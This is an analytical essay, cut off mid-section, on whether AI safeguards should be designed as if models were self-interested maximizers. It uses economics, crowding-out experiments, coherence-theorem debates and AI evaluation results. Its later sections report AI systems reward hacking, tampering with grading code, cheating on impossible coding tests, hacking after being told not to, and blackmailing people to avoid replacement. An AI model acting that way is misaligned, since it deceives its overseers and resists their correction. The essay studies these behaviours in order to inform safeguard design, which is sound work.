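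### The contract with a rogue

The economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan gave a modern defense of Hume's maxim in *Modeling the Individual for Constitutional Analysis* (1985). They argue that people comparing sets of rules should model everyone as *Homo economicus*, the self-interested maximizer of economic theory. They call the model a "useful fiction" and defend it mainly as a method rather than as a description of how people behave.

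They imagine a customer who hires a builder and has to pay much of the price in advance. The customer asks about the builder's reputation and would not hire anyone who seemed likely to cheat. But after choosing a builder who is probably honest, the customer has a lawyer draft the contract as if the builder were a rogue looking for a chance to cheat. The contract exists to protect the customer in case the builder is a rogue, so the lawyer has to think about what a rogue would do.

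The customer uses a forecast to choose the builder and a design standard to draft the contract. An AI developer could similarly test a model's behavior before deciding to deploy it, then design the safeguards assuming the tests were misleading. The example doesn't show that the customer should pay for a contract at all, which Brennan and Buchanan say depends on what the contract costs.

They also want analysts to compare institutions using the same model of behavior for each. If an economist assumes that business owners are selfish and officials are public-spirited, government will look better than the market even if the rules make no difference. Someone comparing two AI safeguards would make the same mistake by testing one against a maximizer and the other against an obedient assistant.

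A contract also needs someone to enforce it. Farrant and Paganelli argue that Buchanan solves the problem of selfish politicians with constitutional rules, but tacitly relies on "angels" to write and enforce those rules. Hume relied on knaves for this too. The House of Commons was strong enough to seize all power, but individual members could gain more by voting with the Crown in return for a reward, so their selfishness limited what the House could do.

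### Why a model of average behavior is too hopeful

Strict rules restrain well-meaning people as well as knaves. A constitutional ban on budget deficits might stop a reckless government from overspending, but it might also stop a prudent one from borrowing to steady the economy. Brennan and Buchanan therefore accept that real motives affect which rules are best. But they argue that a designer who assumes everyone has average motives will choose rules that are too weak, because the harm from misconduct grows faster than the misconduct itself.

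Suppose half the agents subject to a rule exploit it at level 0 and half at level 10, and each causes a loss equal to the square of its level. The average level is 5, so a designer who models everyone as average expects a loss of 5² = 25 per agent. The true expected loss is twice as large:

½ × 0² + ½ × 10² = 50

An agent that caused a loss of 50 would have a level of √50, or about 7.1. Brennan and Buchanan reach the same result with an example in which half of monopolies charge the most profitable price and half charge the competitive price. The loss to society grows with the square of the shortfall in output, so assuming that every monopoly charges the average price gives only half of the true loss.

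This argument supports modeling agents as worse than average, but not as the worst possible. A designer who assumed that every agent was at level 10 would expect a loss of 100, twice the true figure. Brennan and Buchanan say only that the right model is "somewhat closer" to the worst case than the average is.

The difference can change a decision. Suppose a new rule would cap exploitation at level 4, so that the worst agents each cause a loss of 16 instead of 100. The expected loss would fall from 50 to 8, a reduction of 42 per agent. A designer who assumed average agents would expect a reduction of only 9, and one who assumed the worst would expect 84. If following the rule caused a loss of 60 per agent, the designer who assumed the worst would adopt it, although it would do more harm than good.

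When bad agents are rare, the average level is even more misleading, but the worst case is also further from the truth. If loss is the square of an agent's level, and 1% of agents are at level 10 while the rest are at 0, the average level is 0.1, which would give a loss of 0.01. The true expected loss is 1, a hundred times as much. An agent at level 1 would cause that same loss, and level 1 is far below the worst case of 10.

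The argument also depends on how harm grows with the level of exploitation. If the loss were proportional to that level, a model of the average agent would give the right answer. If any exploitation at all caused the full loss of 100, the model would overestimate the loss, giving 100 when the true figure was 50. Harm from AI may well accelerate as exploitation increases, since an AI that cheats on a software test usually does far less damage than one that disables its monitor. But this claim about damage needs its own evidence.

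Brennan and Buchanan concede that how much the exercise matters depends on evidence about people's real motives. If people consider others' interests in all but a few minor matters, rules that harness self-interest are less valuable, and designers can give more weight to other things. Designers can use the method to decide what to assume when drafting a safeguard against selfishness, but not what share of their resources to devote to it.

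Brennan and Buchanan also cite the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who observed that decent people have to protect themselves if they can't tell who is wicked. In one of their examples, two people who care slightly about each other can either cooperate or act selfishly. Acting selfishly gains a person $1 if the other cooperates, but $20 if the other is selfish too. Each will cooperate only if about 90% of the people they might meet would do the same, so a small minority of selfish people can make everyone behave selfishly. They conclude that public spirit survives best under institutions that don't depend on it.

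### Rules that produce knaves

Frey, Stutzer and Benz (2001) draw nearly the opposite conclusion in *Trusting Constitutions*. They argue that rules designed for knaves weaken people's willingness to behave well without being forced to, an effect known as crowding out. People who feel controlled by a rule may stop relying on their own sense of duty, and people whose good will goes unrecognized may lose it. Rules that people find supportive can strengthen this willingness, an effect called crowding in.

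This directly answers the argument from accelerating harm, which assumes that agents stay the same when the rules change. Suppose the honest half of the agents resent the cap at level 4 and begin to exploit the rule as far as the cap allows. Every agent then causes a loss of 16, so the rule saves 34 instead of 42. It is still useful if its burdens add up to less than 34. But if enforcement is so weak that everyone can reach level 10, the expected loss rises to 100, twice what it was without the rule.

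Frey and colleagues support their argument with data on tax evasion in Swiss cantons (regions) from 1965, 1970 and 1978. They compared cantons by how much say citizens had through meetings, referendums and initiatives. After adjusting for audits, fines, tax rates and other factors, they found that the share of income people concealed was 7.7 percentage points below average in the most directly democratic cantons and 4 points above average in those that relied on elected representatives. This fits their theory, but cantons may differ in ways the adjustments miss. The study also compared cantons by political participation, not by whether their tax rules presume dishonesty.

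*A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 1998) reports a better-known experiment at ten day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted the late parents. Six of the centers then introduced a fine of 10 shekels per child for parents who were more than 10 minutes late, while the other four made no change.

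The fine roughly doubled how often parents were late. When the centers dropped it after twelve weeks, the extra lateness continued. In *Policies Designed for Self-Interested Citizens May Undermine "The Moral Sentiments"*, Bowles (2008) suggests that parents had felt an obligation not to inconvenience the teachers, and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. He connects this with Frey's warning that "a constitution for knaves may produce knaves", but accepts that other interpretations are possible. For example, parents might have taken the small fine to mean that nothing worse would happen to them, and a large one might have worked.

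How authorities introduce a fine may matter too. A French city later fined parents who were late to collect their children, but it involved parents in planning the scheme and explained the trouble lateness caused the staff. The results were the opposite of those in Haifa.

Bowles also describes an experiment with Colombian villagers who depended on a forest for their living. In a game, each person decided how much to take from a shared resource. At first they took an amount about halfway between what was best for the group and what was best for themselves. Members of some groups could then talk to each other, but not make binding promises, and they took less. Other groups were given a limit, with fines too small to make obeying it the most profitable choice. These groups stayed close to the limit at first but acted almost entirely selfishly by the last three rounds. The fines had apparently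 removed most of the restraint they had shown before the fines were introduced.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, surveyed fifty experiments and found that crowding out was common and crowding in less so. Economists often assume that incentives and moral motives simply add together, so that a fine leaves a person's sense of duty as strong as before. In the survey's 2009 draft, Bowles and Polanía-Reyes use a formula that allows for interaction. If an incentive of size s is in force, a person contributes

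a = φ + s + λ₀(1 + λ₁ + λ₂s)

Here φ is what a selfish person would contribute without the incentive, and λ₀ is the amount that moral motives would add. A negative λ₁ means that the presence of an incentive weakens those motives, and a negative λ₂ means that larger incentives weaken them more. If both are zero, the effects of the incentive and the motives add together.

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes apply this to an experiment in which 192 German students decided how much to contribute to a shared project. The students contributed 37 units on average, 12 more than the 25 that selfish students would have contributed. The experimenters then offered a bonus to whoever contributed most. With the larger of two bonuses, selfish students would have contributed 50. If good will had still added 12, the students would have contributed 62, but they contributed 53. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes estimate that having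 a bonus at all removed about 21% of the effect of good will, and that crowding out made each increase in the bonus about 26% less effective.

The bonus still raised contributions from 37 to 53. A rule can therefore work despite crowding out, but achieve less than a designer would expect from adding its effect to people's existing good will. Crowding out was stronger with the Haifa fine, where the lost good will outweighed the deterrent. In other experiments, people were less willing to help a stranger load a sofa into a van for a small payment than for nothing, but a moderate payment made them more willing.

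Laboratory results may not carry over to ordinary life. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes mention an experiment in which people who said they had never given to charity gave away 60% of the money they received. They still think the evidence is good enough to show that incentives can change motives. A designer should therefore consider how a rule will affect people who would have behaved well without it, as well as how it will restrain knaves.

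### Training AI on text about bad AI

Language models learn from what people write, and people have written a great deal about AI systems that deceive or attack them. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *consider keeping your threat models private*, argued that publishing descriptions of how AI might do harm could make AI more likely to do it. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment. The effect would parallel Frey's warning, since writing that presumes bad motives in AI would help produce them.

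In an early test, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models from the AI company Anthropic on invented documents about Claude, the company's assistant (*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*). Reward hacking means scoring well on a task's measure of success without achieving the task's purpose. One set of documents described Claude as prone to reward hacking, and another said it never did it. Neither set contained examples of the behavior. In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the unfavorable documents and fell to 3.5% after training on the favorable ones.

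Hu and colleagues then gave a smaller model more realistic further training, which removed the increase in the worst behavior, such as tampering with the code that graded its work, but left slight increases in milder reward hacking. Each set of documents also contained more than 90 million tokens (the word fragments that models process), all on one theme, which is far more text than a few essays on the internet.

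Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained four models from scratch to control the text about AI in each one's training data. The models had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One trained on ordinary text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two trained on ordinary text plus about 1% of invented documents about AI systems facing a high-stakes choice. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

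Tice and colleagues then asked the models how an AI assistant would act in thousands of scenarios, each with one acceptable and one harmful option. They had written the invented documents to match the questions drawn from articles, but not those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful option before any further training.

| Text about AI in training | Article questions | Textbook questions |
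|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amount | 45% | 40% |
| Extra text about AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The extra bad examples had a small effect on the questions they matched and none on the others. Removing text about AI had a larger effect, but the filter removed neutral discussion as well as hostile stories, so the hostile stories may not have caused it. Good examples had by far the largest effect.

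All four models then had the same further training as assistants. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained with good examples chose the harmful option 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained with extra bad examples now also did better than the one trained on ordinary text. Tice and colleagues suggest that including examples of bad behavior early in training may make the behavior easier to train away later. They also acknowledge that choosing between two written options is a simple test, and that they lacked the resources to repeat the training runs to measure chance variation.

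OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a larger test. OpenAI trained a model similar in size to its o4-mini on about 340 million tokens of the same good or bad documents, then trained it to reason about mathematics and code. On the questions that Tice and colleagues had written, the good documents still led to better answers than the bad ones, but the differences were smaller. In more realistic conversations, the two sets of documents usually had similar effects, and both versions did at least as well as a model trained on neither. When the model acted as an agent, there was no significant difference on average.

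In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report better results from a different mixture of text. They wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people in a fictional scenario where it was about to be replaced. They think the behavior came largely from expectations about AI that Claude picked up in pre-training, probably from science fiction, and that later training had not covered this kind of situation. In a related test, Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a different name. Training on stories about admirable AI and documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from the documents about principles lasted through reinforcement learning.

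These results could fit together if background reading matters most where later training gives a model little guidance. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) tested this with an invented job in which a model chose ships for trading voyages. The researchers first trained the model on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who followed a charter of fair rules, then gave it 8,192 examples in which the fair choice was also the most profitable. When fairness and profit later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

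Baines and colleagues then changed 164 of the examples (2%) to favor profit over the charter and repeated the experiment. The model followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation it still endorsed the charter about as often as before, so its stated values did not reliably predict its choices. The task was artificial and the training much simpler than a leading company's, but the result suggests that a few examples of behavior can outweigh extensive training on text about values.

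*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar gap between belief and behavior. Models that learn reward hacking sometimes start to misbehave in unrelated ways. Training a model on documents saying that reward hacking was compatible with being a well-behaved AI led it to express this belief, even under adversarial questioning, but did not prevent the wider misbehavior. Models that instead received instructions during training that presented the hacking as acceptable behaved almost as well as models that had never learned to hack. This resembles the Haifa result in one respect, because what an act seemed to mean in its setting affected what the learner took from it.

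The strongest argument against worrying is that later training has the most influence on a model's behavior. AI Futures Project's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* points out that assistants mostly behave as their developers train them to, not like robots in films, and expects the influence of later training to grow. It also notes that any single essay is a tiny part of a model's training data, and that developers can filter that data if the effect proves important. The experiments mostly support this view for situations that later training covers well. The blackmail result gives reason for caution in unfamiliar situations, where developers most need their safeguards.

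### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Crowding out weakens good motives that people already have. The parents in Haifa felt some obligation to the teachers before the day-care centers fined them, and the centers had no way to restore it afterward. Developers have more influence over an AI's motives because they choose its training. They can build strict safeguards and also train the system on examples of good conduct, as Anthropic did.

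Developers can also keep a design assumption separate from what they teach the system. When a day-care center fines parents, they inevitably find out and learn something about how the center sees them. But engineers can design a sealed computer to hold a maximizer and leave the design documents out of the training data. The separation is imperfect, since an AI agent may discover its restrictions while working or read about them online.

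Bowles gives four explanations for crowding out in people. An incentive can suggest that selfishness is appropriate, change what people want over time, reduce their sense of autonomy, or reveal that someone distrusts them. A language model might also infer from a rule what kind of behavior fits the situation. But the experiments on training text don't show that a model resents being controlled, and they didn't test whether monitoring or restricting a model makes it behave worse. A direct test would give the same model the same tasks with and without a rule that openly presumes bad intentions, and compare its behavior in matters the rule didn't cover.

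The lasting effect in Haifa also depended on parents learning from experience. A model with fixed weights doesn't learn from a restriction in that way, but the experience could still affect later behavior if the model has a memory or if developers train a later model on records of its work.

Hume's remedy may be harder to apply to AI than to Parliament. He expected knaves to check each other because each would betray the group for a private reward. Copies of one AI model might all want the same outcome, and then none would gain by informing on the others. Copies are also less varied than a human population. In the calculation above, half the agents were honest and could have watched the other half, but a thousand copies of one model might all be at level 0 or all at level 10.

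## Arguments that capable AI systems will be maximizers

Some AI researchers forecast that capable AI systems will be maximizers, or something close. This goes further than Hume, who wanted constitutions to withstand knaves but did not believe that most people were knaves. The researchers have two main arguments. One is that a system that isn't a maximizer will sometimes needlessly give up things it values, which a capable system would avoid. The other is that training for success on hard tasks produces systems that search for whatever works.

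People who make this forecast may mean any of three things:

- Literal maximizing: capable AI systems will break a restriction for any gain in expected utility, however small.
- Persistence: they will pursue goals around most obstacles, but may pass up small gains and respect some restrictions.
- Convergence: they will come closer to maximizing as their capability grows, whatever they are like at first.

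Designers might be able to constrain a persistent system by making sure it never gains much from breaking a rule, but a literal maximizer would break the rule for even a small gain. *What are we assuming about utility functions?* draws a similar distinction between the first human-level AI and later, far more capable systems, and suggests that the pressure to behave like a maximizer grows with capability. It predicts that early human-level AI will be about as goal-directed as people, who pursue goals fairly well without having consistent utility functions.

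### The argument from sure losses

Suppose someone prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), Yudkowsky shows how to take money from this person. They start with a mushroom slice and pay a cent to swap it for pineapple. They then swap the pineapple for onion and the onion for mushroom at no charge, which leaves them with the slice they started with and one cent less. Philosophers call this a money pump. A trader who charged a cent for every swap would make $30 after 1,000 rounds.

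No utility function fits these preferences, because onion would need a higher number than pineapple, pineapple a higher number than mushroom, and mushroom a higher number than onion. An agent without circular preferences can still make wasteful trades. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3 apples. She ends up with 1 orange and only 5 apples, because she gave 4 apples for each orange and got back fewer. To avoid such losses, she has to trade as if each fruit had a consistent value.

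Thornley sets out the general argument, which he rejects, in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He calls a strategy dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect the agent cares about and worse in none. The argument then runs:

1. An agent that no one can represent as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI systems will not choose dominated strategies.
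3. So people will be able to represent sufficiently advanced AI systems as maximizing expected utility.

The second premise is plausible for large and obvious losses but weaker for small ones, because the computation needed to avoid a small loss may be worth more than the loss. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect consistency is usually impossible to compute in complicated problems, but he replies that people may not be able to spot the remaining mistakes of a much more intelligent machine, so it would make sense for them to treat it as consistent. This is a reason not to rely on finding a particular mistake, but it doesn't show that the machine will be a literal maximizer.

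### Any behavior fits some utility function

The conclusion is also less alarming than it sounds. AI safety researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that one can describe almost anything as maximizing some utility function. Suppose an AI always leaves its off-switch alone. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a be the AI's next action, and define:

U(h, a) = 1 if the AI would in fact take action a after history h, and 0 otherwise

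The AI gets the highest possible score at every step, so it maximizes U perfectly. An AI that always disables its off-switch would also get a perfect score on a utility function built from its own behavior, and so would a robot that only twitches. We therefore can't predict what an AI will do to its off-switch just from knowing that it maximizes some utility function. If that function rewards obedience, for example, the AI gains nothing by disobeying.

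Even the pizza buyer might not have lost anything, because they may enjoy swapping slices enough to pay a cent for it. The money pump shows a loss only if the buyer cares about the slice and money they end up with and not about how they got them.

A commenter on *What are we assuming about utility functions?* found no good way to rule out odd utility functions like these. Requiring the function to be simple would exclude human values, which are complicated. Requiring it to depend only on the present state of the world would exclude them too, because people care about history and would prevent past suffering if they could. Requiring that people can understand it would exclude an AI that worked out and adopted the values of an octopus.

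The argument from sure losses therefore also needs the premise that the AI cares mainly about outcomes and not about how it acts. Given that premise, the argument has some force. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, defends it against Shah, arguing that it describes a pressure on AI systems but does not prove where they will end up. An AI that wants more apples and notices that its trades are losing apples has a reason to change how it trades.

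Training could make the missing premise true. If developers grade an AI on its results, an AI that goes in circles will score badly, even if it prefers to go in circles. But this argument depends on how developers train AI systems, which no theorem about rational choice can establish. Developers can also grade conduct, for example by marking down an AI that breaks a rule to finish its work.

### Agents that can't rank every pair of options

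Thornley's own objection is to the first premise. The usual source for it is a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They proved that one can represent an agent as maximizing expected utility if and only if its preferences meet four conditions:

- Completeness: given any two options, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
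- Independence: if it prefers X to Y, it also prefers a chance p of X to the same chance of Y, when both gambles otherwise give Z.
- Continuity: if it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, then some gamble between X and Z is better than Y, and some other gamble between them is worse.

The theorem doesn't cover losses, so it takes a separate argument to show that an agent that violates one of its conditions is certain to lose something. Gustafsson (2022) gives such arguments in *Money-Pump Arguments* to show that these violations are irrational. Thornley replies that Gustafsson assumes completeness in arguing for the other three conditions, so an agent with incomplete preferences could avoid all of those arguments.

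An agent with one of Thornley's preferential gaps violates completeness. In his example, an agent can't rank a Fabergé egg against its long-lost wedding album, with or without a dollar added to the egg. A trader could try to exploit this. The agent starts with the egg and the dollar, swaps them for the album, and then swaps the album for the egg alone. Its preferences allow both swaps, and after both it has one dollar less.

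But its preferences don't force it to make both swaps. Thornley suggests that it never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After trading the egg and the dollar for the album, it would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone. He proves that this rule never makes the agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can plan ahead.

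Real agents rarely know which trades are coming. Suppose the agent gives up the egg and the dollar for the album, a thief takes the album, and the police can recover only the egg or a cheap copy of it. Both are worse than what the agent turned down, so the rule forbids both. Thornley answers that a loss like this comes from ignorance, not from a defect in the agent's preferences. He's right, but real AI systems will often be ignorant of what's coming, so training might still favor some other way of choosing.

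One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* called the title "just straightforwardly wrong" and thought Thornley needed a stronger case against completeness. Other researchers say the relevant theorems are others, such as the complete class theorem, which does mention dominated strategies. Thornley points out that this theorem also assumes complete preferences. So the disagreement is partly about what counts as a "theorem", but mostly about whether capable agents will be able to rank all their options.

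### The pizza contract

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, once gave a similar defense of incomplete preferences in "Why Subagents?". He imagined an agent that never trades anchovy pizza for mushroom or mushroom for anchovy. No utility function over toppings describes this agent, but nobody can drain its money through a series of trades. Wentworth suggested thinking of such an agent as a committee of maximizers in which each member has a veto, and he thought financial markets worked this way.

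He later changed his mind. In *Why Not Subagents?*, Wentworth and David Lorell argue that the committee members would do better by signing a contract. They imagine themselves sharing a pizza and accepting a trade only if both of them like it. For the three toppings that matter here, their utilities are:

| Topping | David | John |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 |

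John vetoes any trade from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any trade from anchovy to pepperoni. Suppose that half the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and half the time they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. With the vetoes, they keep what they have, which is worth an average of 2 points to David and 1.5 to John. If both give up their vetoes, they get anchovy half the time and pepperoni half the time, which raises the averages to 2.5 for David and 2 for John.

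After signing, the pair behave like one agent that prefers pepperoni to anchovy and anchovy to mushroom. If one kind of offer is more common than the other, they can still both gain by choosing at random which vetoes to give up. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a system with incomplete preferences has a reason to complete them, and so to become a maximizer. They present this as an intuitive argument, not a rigorous proof. It assumes, among other things, that the members agree about which offers are likely.

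Sami Petersen replied with a formal analysis, *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His agent compares whole plans in advance, discards any plan if it prefers another to it, and may pick any that remain. Petersen proves that such an agent avoids both sure losses and missed sure gains, even under uncertainty. In the pizza example, it would discard the plan of refusing both trades, because accepting both is better for David and for John. But it could accept both trades or only one, since neither member's utilities rule out any of those three plans. It gets the benefit of the contract without ranking anchovy against the other toppings.

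An agent like this can appear to have complete preferences once it starts to act. Petersen describes a hungry and thirsty mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. When it sets off toward the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but the mule could just as well have chosen the water. Petersen also considers agents that meet options they hadn't thought of, and proves limits on how closely their choices can come to resemble complete preferences.

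So a capable agent can avoid waste without being a maximizer, though Wentworth and Lorell show that some agents would gain by becoming one. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) concludes that rational agents don't have to maximize expected utility, and that expected utility theory is only weakly informative about how AI systems will behave. It recommends studying how AI systems work and what economic or evolutionary pressures act on them. The second argument for the forecast is about such pressures.

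### The argument from training on hard tasks

Yudkowsky and Soares restate the second argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In the book's online supplement, *Resources for Chapter 3*, they say that an AI "wants" something if it reliably steers toward an outcome, anticipating obstacles and adapting to change. A thermostat keeps a room at a steady temperature but doesn't qualify because, as *The Road to Wanting* explains, it doesn't predict what its actions will do or search for actions that lead to a preferred result.

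The argument has four steps:

1. AI companies will keep training systems to succeed at harder and longer tasks.
2. Success at such tasks requires a system to find its way around obstacles that nobody foresaw.
3. Training will therefore favor systems that search persistently for whatever works.
4. Such systems will treat restrictions as obstacles too.

Another page of the supplement, *How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, illustrates the second step with medical research. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if a simple drug can cure Alzheimer's disease, an AI might find it through good intuitions about drugs. A cure for cancer seems to them more likely to require a deep understanding of biology. They expect that only an AI that plans its own experiments and persists through failure could cure aging.

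Developers who train systems on long tasks will reward persistence much more heavily than those who train on short ones. Suppose each step of a task has a 20% chance of presenting an obstacle. One system gives up when it meets an obstacle, and another gets around 90% of them. On a one-step task, they succeed 80% and 98% of the time. On a ten-step task, the system that gives up succeeds about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰), while the persistent one succeeds about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰).

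The argument is weaker for restrictions than for obstacles. Suppose the only way around the remaining 10% of obstacles is forbidden, such as using someone else's password. A system that does this finishes every task, so if developers grade only the finished work, training will favor it over the system that finishes 82%. Training will favor the system that stops at those obstacles if developers usually notice the stolen password and penalize its use heavily. The argument is therefore a reason to expect violations mainly where graders can't see what the AI did, or don't check.

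It also gives little support to the prediction that AI systems will literally maximize. Suppose a trick would raise the persistent system's success rate from 81.7% to 81.8%. Developers would need more than a million attempts with each version to reliably distinguish this improvement from luck. Small advantages can build up over a long training run, but training rewards the last small gains in performance far less than it rewards getting past common obstacles.

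Some very capable systems search for solutions only within set limits. A chess program can beat every human player while considering only legal moves, so it never looks for a way to tamper with its opponent's clock. Yudkowsky and Soares are concerned with general-purpose systems, which use computers and talk to people and so have many more options. They cite o1, a model that OpenAI trained to solve puzzles in general and that later found an unexpected way through a computer-security test.

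A system can also be able to plan without acting on its plans. A commenter on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* noted that a person can think up ways to destroy the world without wanting to do it. Similarly, navigation software finds good routes but doesn't drive the car. People could ask an AI for plans and carry out the ones they approve, although this will be less useful to companies that want an AI to do a whole job unattended.

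### What evolution selected for

Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI training with human evolution. Prehistoric people who worked to get a hot meal, a sharper axe or an attractive mate left more descendants than people who sat idle. People came to want these things for their own sake, though natural selection could in principle have given them a single desire for descendants, with everything else as a means to it. The desires they did have served reproduction well enough until people became clever enough to invent birth control.

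Soares had made the same point in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, arguing that a system that succeeds at long tasks has to behave as if it wants something, but needn't want what its developers trained it to achieve. Aliens watching early humans might have said that humans acted as if they wanted to spread their genes, but the aliens would have been wrong about what humans would do later.

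The comparison between evolution and AI training is fair evidence for persistence, since evolution produced creatures that keep pursuing their goals when they meet obstacles. But those creatures aren't literal maximizers. People have many conflicting desires, and they often follow a rule when they could gain a little by breaking it. Evolutionary selection also depended only on how many descendants people left, whereas developers can inspect a system's conduct and correct it during training. If the comparison holds, it suggests that AI systems will be persistent, with several goals and some scruples, though the goals might not be ones anybody chose.

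### Whether reward becomes the aim

Alex Turner, who also works on AI safety, objects to the assumption that a system trained with rewards will try to get reward. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the algorithm changes the network's weights after each action by:

Δθ = α × R × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for the weights, π(a | s) is the probability that the network takes action a in situation s, and the last term is the direction of change in the weights that makes the action more likely. α is a small number that sets the step size. R is the reward, which determines how strongly the algorithm reinforces that action. The formula does not require the network to represent reward or have it as a goal.

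Turner argues that reward shapes a model's habits. If a coding model earns reward after reading the error message and rerunning the tests, training strengthens those habits. The model may never develop the aim of getting a high score by any available means. If it never tries to tamper with the scoring program during training, there is no successful tampering for training to reinforce.

Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) raise a related doubt about the theory in *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers can treat reinforcement learning purely as maximizing reward because they assume that an agent's current state contains everything relevant about its past. Modern neural network agents have to construct their own representation of that state, which may never meet the assumption.

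Turner's objection is a good reason not to expect reward itself to be the goal. It weakens Soares's version of the argument much less, because Soares also denies that a system will want what its developers trained it for. Training can reinforce a habit of planning, which means imagining several actions, predicting their results and picking the one that looks best. A system with that habit will try things it was never directly rewarded for. How broadly it applies the habit, and whether it would ever apply it to its own restrictions, depends on the training.

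### Whether more capable systems come closer to maximizing

Both arguments fit the convergence forecast better than the forecast of literal maximizing. More capable systems can notice smaller losses and search more options, and developers will train them on longer tasks. If AI systems come to modify themselves or design their successors, they might also make bargains among their own conflicting goals, like the pizza contract.

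But learning can also make an agent less consistent. A student who learns a new method from a textbook can solve more problems, even though the method may conflict with things the student already believed. People who gain new abilities often gain new desires too. Capability could therefore increase for a long time without a matching increase in consistency, and the theorems don't imply how quickly consistency should follow capability.

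Critics of Yudkowsky and Soares's book complained that it hadn't updated the argument enough for a decade of progress in deep learning. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) objects instead that the argument can't be tested. The forecast that capable systems will converge on maximizing is open to this objection, because if a model respects its restrictions, a defender can always say that it isn't capable enough yet.

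Defenders had already faced a version of this complaint in 2023, when people asked why language models didn't seem to want anything. One commenter on *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* agreed that the models had no stable preferences over time unless prompted or set up to have them, but had predicted such preferences only for later systems built to act as agents. That answer is reasonable as long as the prediction can eventually be tested, and developers now sell agents on which to test it.

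Defenders of the convergence forecast could make it testable by predicting how the smallest gain for which a model breaks a rule will change from one generation of models to the next. Testers would have to keep the chance of getting caught the same for every model. The forecast would look right if that gain shrank steadily toward zero, and doubtful if it stayed large while the models' other abilities improved.

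## How tested AI systems behave when breaking a rule pays

A literal maximizer would be easy to recognize in a well-designed test. If a tester ran the same situation a hundred times, the system should break the rule close to 0 times or close to 100, depending on whether it gained by doing so. If the tester slowly increased the gain from breaking the rule, the violation rate should jump from near 0 to near 100 percent.

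The wording of a prompt should affect a system that maximizes only its score only if it changes the payoffs. A request not to cheat doesn't make cheating less effective, so a maximizer would ignore it unless it took the request as a sign that someone would check. A system that is merely persistent might obey the request, or obey it only in some runs.

Most real tests are less informative than this. Developers record how often a model breaks a rule, but they rarely know the model's estimates of the gain and of the chance of getting caught. A model that breaks rules in 39% of a varied set of scenarios could be a maximizer for which breaking the rule had the higher expected value in 39% of them. Running one scenario repeatedly, or changing only its wording, gives better evidence.

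### Tasks that only a cheat can pass

Coding tasks are convenient for measuring reward hacking because a program either passes its tests or fails them. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) uses coding tasks altered so that no honest solution can pass. For example, the instructions might specify a program that adds two numbers, while the test requires 2 + 2 to equal 5. Any model that passes must have cheated, so researchers can identify cheating without guessing at the model's intentions.

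Leading models cheated frequently on these tasks, and stronger models generally cheated more. The frequent cheating matches the persistence forecast, since the models worked around an obstacle. The pattern across models also seems to fit the convergence forecast, that systems come closer to maximizing as they grow more capable. But a weak model may fail to cheat because it can't work out how, so the higher rate among stronger models could come from greater skill, greater willingness, or both.

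A later comparison suggests the opposite. Anthropic tested its models on tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen, with prompts that told them not to hack. According to *Section 4a*, a summary of the alignment tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.6 hacked 31.6% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 20.6%. Mythos Preview, Anthropic's most capable model when it published the card in April, hacked 3.8% of the time.

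If hacking reliably raised the score on these tasks, none of the three models behaved like a literal score maximizer. The two older models fit the persistence forecast reasonably well, because they often hacked after being told not to. Mythos Preview rarely did, though it was presumably at least as able to find a hack. Three models from one company can't establish a trend, but they show that a more capable model can be more obedient.

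### Four break-ins during security exercises

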